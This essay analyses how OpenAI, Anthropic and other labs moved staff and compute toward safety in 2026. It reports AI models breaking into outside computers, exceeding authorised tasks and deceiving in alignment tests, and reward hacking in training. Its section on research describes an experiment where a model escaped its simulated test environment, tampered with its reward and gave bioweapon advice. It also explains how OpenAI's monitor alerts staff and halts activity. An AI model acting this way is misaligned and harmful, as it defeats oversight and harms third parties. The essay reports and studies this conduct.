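OpenAI's new monitoring is a more lasting use of resources. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and any other use of Astra with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to stop the activity.

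The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the work it covers, that OpenAI won't charge customers for it, and that the company hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. If the covered work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add about 5% to the total, and if it used half, about 10%.

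In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. News broke on the 28th that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

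Giving up a finished model because of its alignment results is stronger evidence of restraint than postponing an experiment. But a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a worse product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably cost it a month or two of sales from a better model, plus whatever it spent fixing the problem.

### What Anthropic gave up

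Anthropic began its first large transfer of staff three months before OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic thought its defences weren't keeping up with its own use of AI agents or with well-funded attackers, who might want to steal Mythos. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

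Also in April, Anthropic paused changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains, for about a month. The company was creating them faster than it could check them, and a model that learns to cheat on its practice tasks may misbehave elsewhere. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and brought them back only after fixing them.

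After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped using riskier training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it needed the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most of the work had resumed by the end of August.

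The later delay took more resources from capabilities research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the dozens of staff who moved first came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). The 100 or more who followed included senior technical leaders. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

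The cost of starting a training run six weeks late depends on what the next model would have earned. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. If the new model would have raised sales by 20% (an invented figure), a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue. The true delay may be shorter. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei said in a note to his November essay that smaller research projects had continued and would make up some of the lost time.

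Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models while safety and security caught up, according to Scripps News. He called the resulting delays "costly".

The steps differ considerably in what the lab did, what it cost and what pressure came before it.

| Step | Probable cost | Public pressure beforehand |
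|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: engineers to security, training environments frozen | Weeks or months of new features; a month of changes to training | Neither the disclosures nor the letter had happened |
| OpenAI, July and August: training pause | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Its own disclosure and, for part of the pause, the letter |
| OpenAI, August: wider monitoring | About 20% extra compute on the work it covers | Disclosures by three labs, and the letter |
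| Anthropic, August: riskier training and hacking tests paused | Several weeks of some training and testing | The disclosures and the letter |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | One release | The same, plus Coxon's resignation and a bill in the Senate |
| Anthropic, October and November: training delay, over 100 staff moved | At least six weeks before a large run; lost work on capabilities | The same, plus the White House Accord and scrutiny from investors |

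### How much of it was research

Most of the resources that moved went to security and safeguards. The 150 engineers removed unnecessary access to sensitive systems and tightened Anthropic's networks. OpenAI's monitoring can stop a dangerous action without explaining why the model attempted it. Both measures were sensible responses to models that had broken into other people's computers, but they did not necessarily produce new knowledge about alignment.

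Anthropic suspected that flawed practice tasks had contributed to the incidents, and it ran one experiment to test this. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, then gave the model hacking tests in which another AI simulated the computer systems.

The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack the systems of both the simulated company and outsiders. It would also interfere with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The result supports the theory that learning to cheat on narrow tasks can lead to much more dangerous behaviour, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating was the only cause of the July incidents.

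This research has an obvious use in Anthropic's own training. Less is known about whether research on future systems gained resources. The published accounts of the November transfers group alignment with security, monitoring and safeguards, and don't give the number of staff who went to each. If a quarter of the roughly 150 people went to alignment research, Anthropic would have gained nearly 40 alignment researchers, more than *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in technical safety at all of Google DeepMind. The number would hardly have changed if nearly all of the 150 went to security.

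OpenAI said in August that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research and applying its main alignment methods to more stages of training. It did not say how many people or processors it was devoting to either effort.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other three labs seems to have announced a comparable transfer of staff or compute.

Google took the longest to disclose an incident, about four months, and did so only after a journalist asked. According to KTVU, Gemini guessed passwords in one of the three break-ins and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Anthropic, by contrast, searched its own records as soon as it learned of OpenAI's incident.

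Meta blamed its break-in on an error by Irregular, a company testing Muse's hacking skills. Meta also delayed Muse for safety work. But when OpenAI announced its pause, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as doing the opposite.

xAI doesn't appear among the labs that disclosed break-ins, and none of the four employers with the most signatories on the letter was xAI. Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but no known change in xAI's staff or compute followed.

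Google and Meta had the same kind of incident as Anthropic and faced the same press and Congress. If a break-in were enough to make a lab move a lot of resources to safety, we would expect to see Google and Meta move more. They may have moved people without saying so, but it seems more likely that the effect of an incident depends on who runs the lab and who works there.

### Which pressures fit the dates

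Lab leaders feared the technology long before 2026, so fear alone can't explain why labs acted that year. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when early research results made him realise that he would see machines smarter than people in his lifetime. Within months, OpenAI's Superalignment team was struggling to get compute. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a real company, and OpenAI's tests then suggested that a more capable model was coming. This new evidence of danger fits the timing of OpenAI's pause well. It also fits OpenAI's choice to restrict Astra most heavily. Astra played no part in the break-in, so an executive worried mainly about appearances would have had less reason to single it out.

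Fear of liability could also explain the timing. A company whose product breaks into somebody's computer can expect legal claims, and Anthropic warned investors that people might sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An incident gives a lab evidence of danger and exposes it to lawsuits at the same time, so timing alone can't distinguish the two motives. The kind of work funded offers a small clue. Fear of lawsuits is a good reason to fund containment and monitoring, which received most of the resources, but a weaker reason to study how cheating in training changes a model.

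The effect of staff pressure is harder to judge. OpenAI's first restrictions came immediately after the incident, so they probably predate the letter. But the letter came before the August announcements, and the OpenAI researcher known as Roon wondered publicly whether the pauses meant the letter had succeeded. OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety-related teams. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company knows what its researchers had threatened.

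The prospect of regulation probably mattered more in the autumn than in August. The labs had reason to worry about rules even if their own models caused no trouble. Anthropic's prospectus warned that a serious incident at any lab could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But President Trump opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so a strict federal law was far from certain. The 14-day wait is the step most clearly connected to legislation, since Amodei presented it as a trial of a longer wait he wants Congress to require.

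Cynics prefer to explain the shift by the labs' concern for their public image before a share listing. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to list its shares only days before an earlier call to slow AI development. OpenAI was also preparing to list, and it and Anthropic were the two labs that announced pauses. Google, Meta and xAI's owner already had public shareholders.

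Anthropic's announcements don't fit this explanation very well. It waited until 31 August to describe the transfers it had made in April. On 14 August, when a pause would have earned it favourable headlines, it argued that its safeguards made pausing its most capable models unnecessary. On 26 October it disclosed the delayed training run among the risks that could cost investors money, and it made the delay a public statement of principle only after the shares were trading. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it could have promoted it in October.

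The October disclosure also narrows the possible causes of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus already mentioned a recent decision to postpone pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. This seems to be the delay Amodei announced on 30 November. If so, Anthropic made the decision before METR reported the acceleration in the company's research and before over a thousand people signed the statement calling it unsafe. Those events may still have influenced the transfer of the additional 100 staff.

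Anthropic's April transfers are the best evidence of unprompted action in this sequence, because they came before the letter and before the break-ins became public. But Anthropic also had a strong business reason for them, because a thief who copied Mythos would have taken one of its most valuable assets, and better training tasks produce better models. The transfers show that a lab will interrupt product work for safeguards that protect its own business, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do so for research that mainly benefits everyone else.

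### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI's decision to shelve its model became public, the companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

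These deadlines could make the most difference at SpaceX, which owns the lab with the least published safety work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams, so they could probably meet that part of the agreement without hiring anyone. The announced terms don't require a minimum number of staff or a share of compute, and a company could fill its safety team with people who check products before release.

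The Accord can't have caused the pauses of July and August. It may have made later steps easier, since each lab knew that its rivals would face some of the same costs. Labs may also have signed it partly to prevent a stricter law. It is too early to tell whether the Accord has led labs to move any resources they wouldn't have moved anyway, because the first deadline hasn't arrived.

### When a government penalises restraint

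Meanwhile, the same administration was penalising Anthropic for a different kind of restraint. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can cause a supplier to lose government business.

On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California had already found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security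 risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute is about how customers may use a model, not how much a lab spends on research. But the majority's reasoning could affect safety work, because a developer needs some continuing influence over a model to correct dangerous behaviour or block misuse. If that influence counts against a supplier, a lab that wants military contracts has a reason to build fewer such safeguards.

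Anthropic kept its restrictions despite the penalty, which suggests that its leaders will sometimes accept a loss for their principles. But four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic over limits it had set alone, the companies signed safety commitments that the White House had approved. A cautious executive at another lab might conclude that adopting whatever precautions the government requests is safer than inventing new ones.

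### Critics and the labs' replies

Some critics think the steps were real but far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly longer.

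The 14-day wait might achieve more. If it stayed in force while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians and highly uncertain, and Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years.

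Amodei replies that six weeks is a long time in such a close race, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A six-week delay can hurt one company's position and still add only days to the time everyone has to prepare. How Anthropic uses the six weeks may matter more than the length of the delay, especially if the people it moved stay in their new jobs when training starts.

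Other critics doubt that the delay is what it appears to be. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new run begin. The 14-day wait is also hard to verify. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, Anthropic decides what counts as such work, and Amodei didn't say that anyone would check. This secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to respond with their own restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

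Tech Trenches nevertheless accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since the delay appeared in its prospectus. It also cautions against reading too much into the 15.9% jump in Anthropic's shares on 30 November, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors may have cared about the delay more than the price suggests.

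Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the August pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that the industry needs slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify, and that companies should use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. Anthropic had already said it wanted a verifiable system for the whole industry as soon as possible. In his November essay, Amodei went further and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers that line conclusive.

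OpenAI's leaders have made a similar case. In early September, Pachocki called for labs to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The same weekend, OpenAI published figures showing that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. Unless much of that extra labour goes to safety, pausing individual training runs will do little to stop capabilities research from getting further ahead of safety research.
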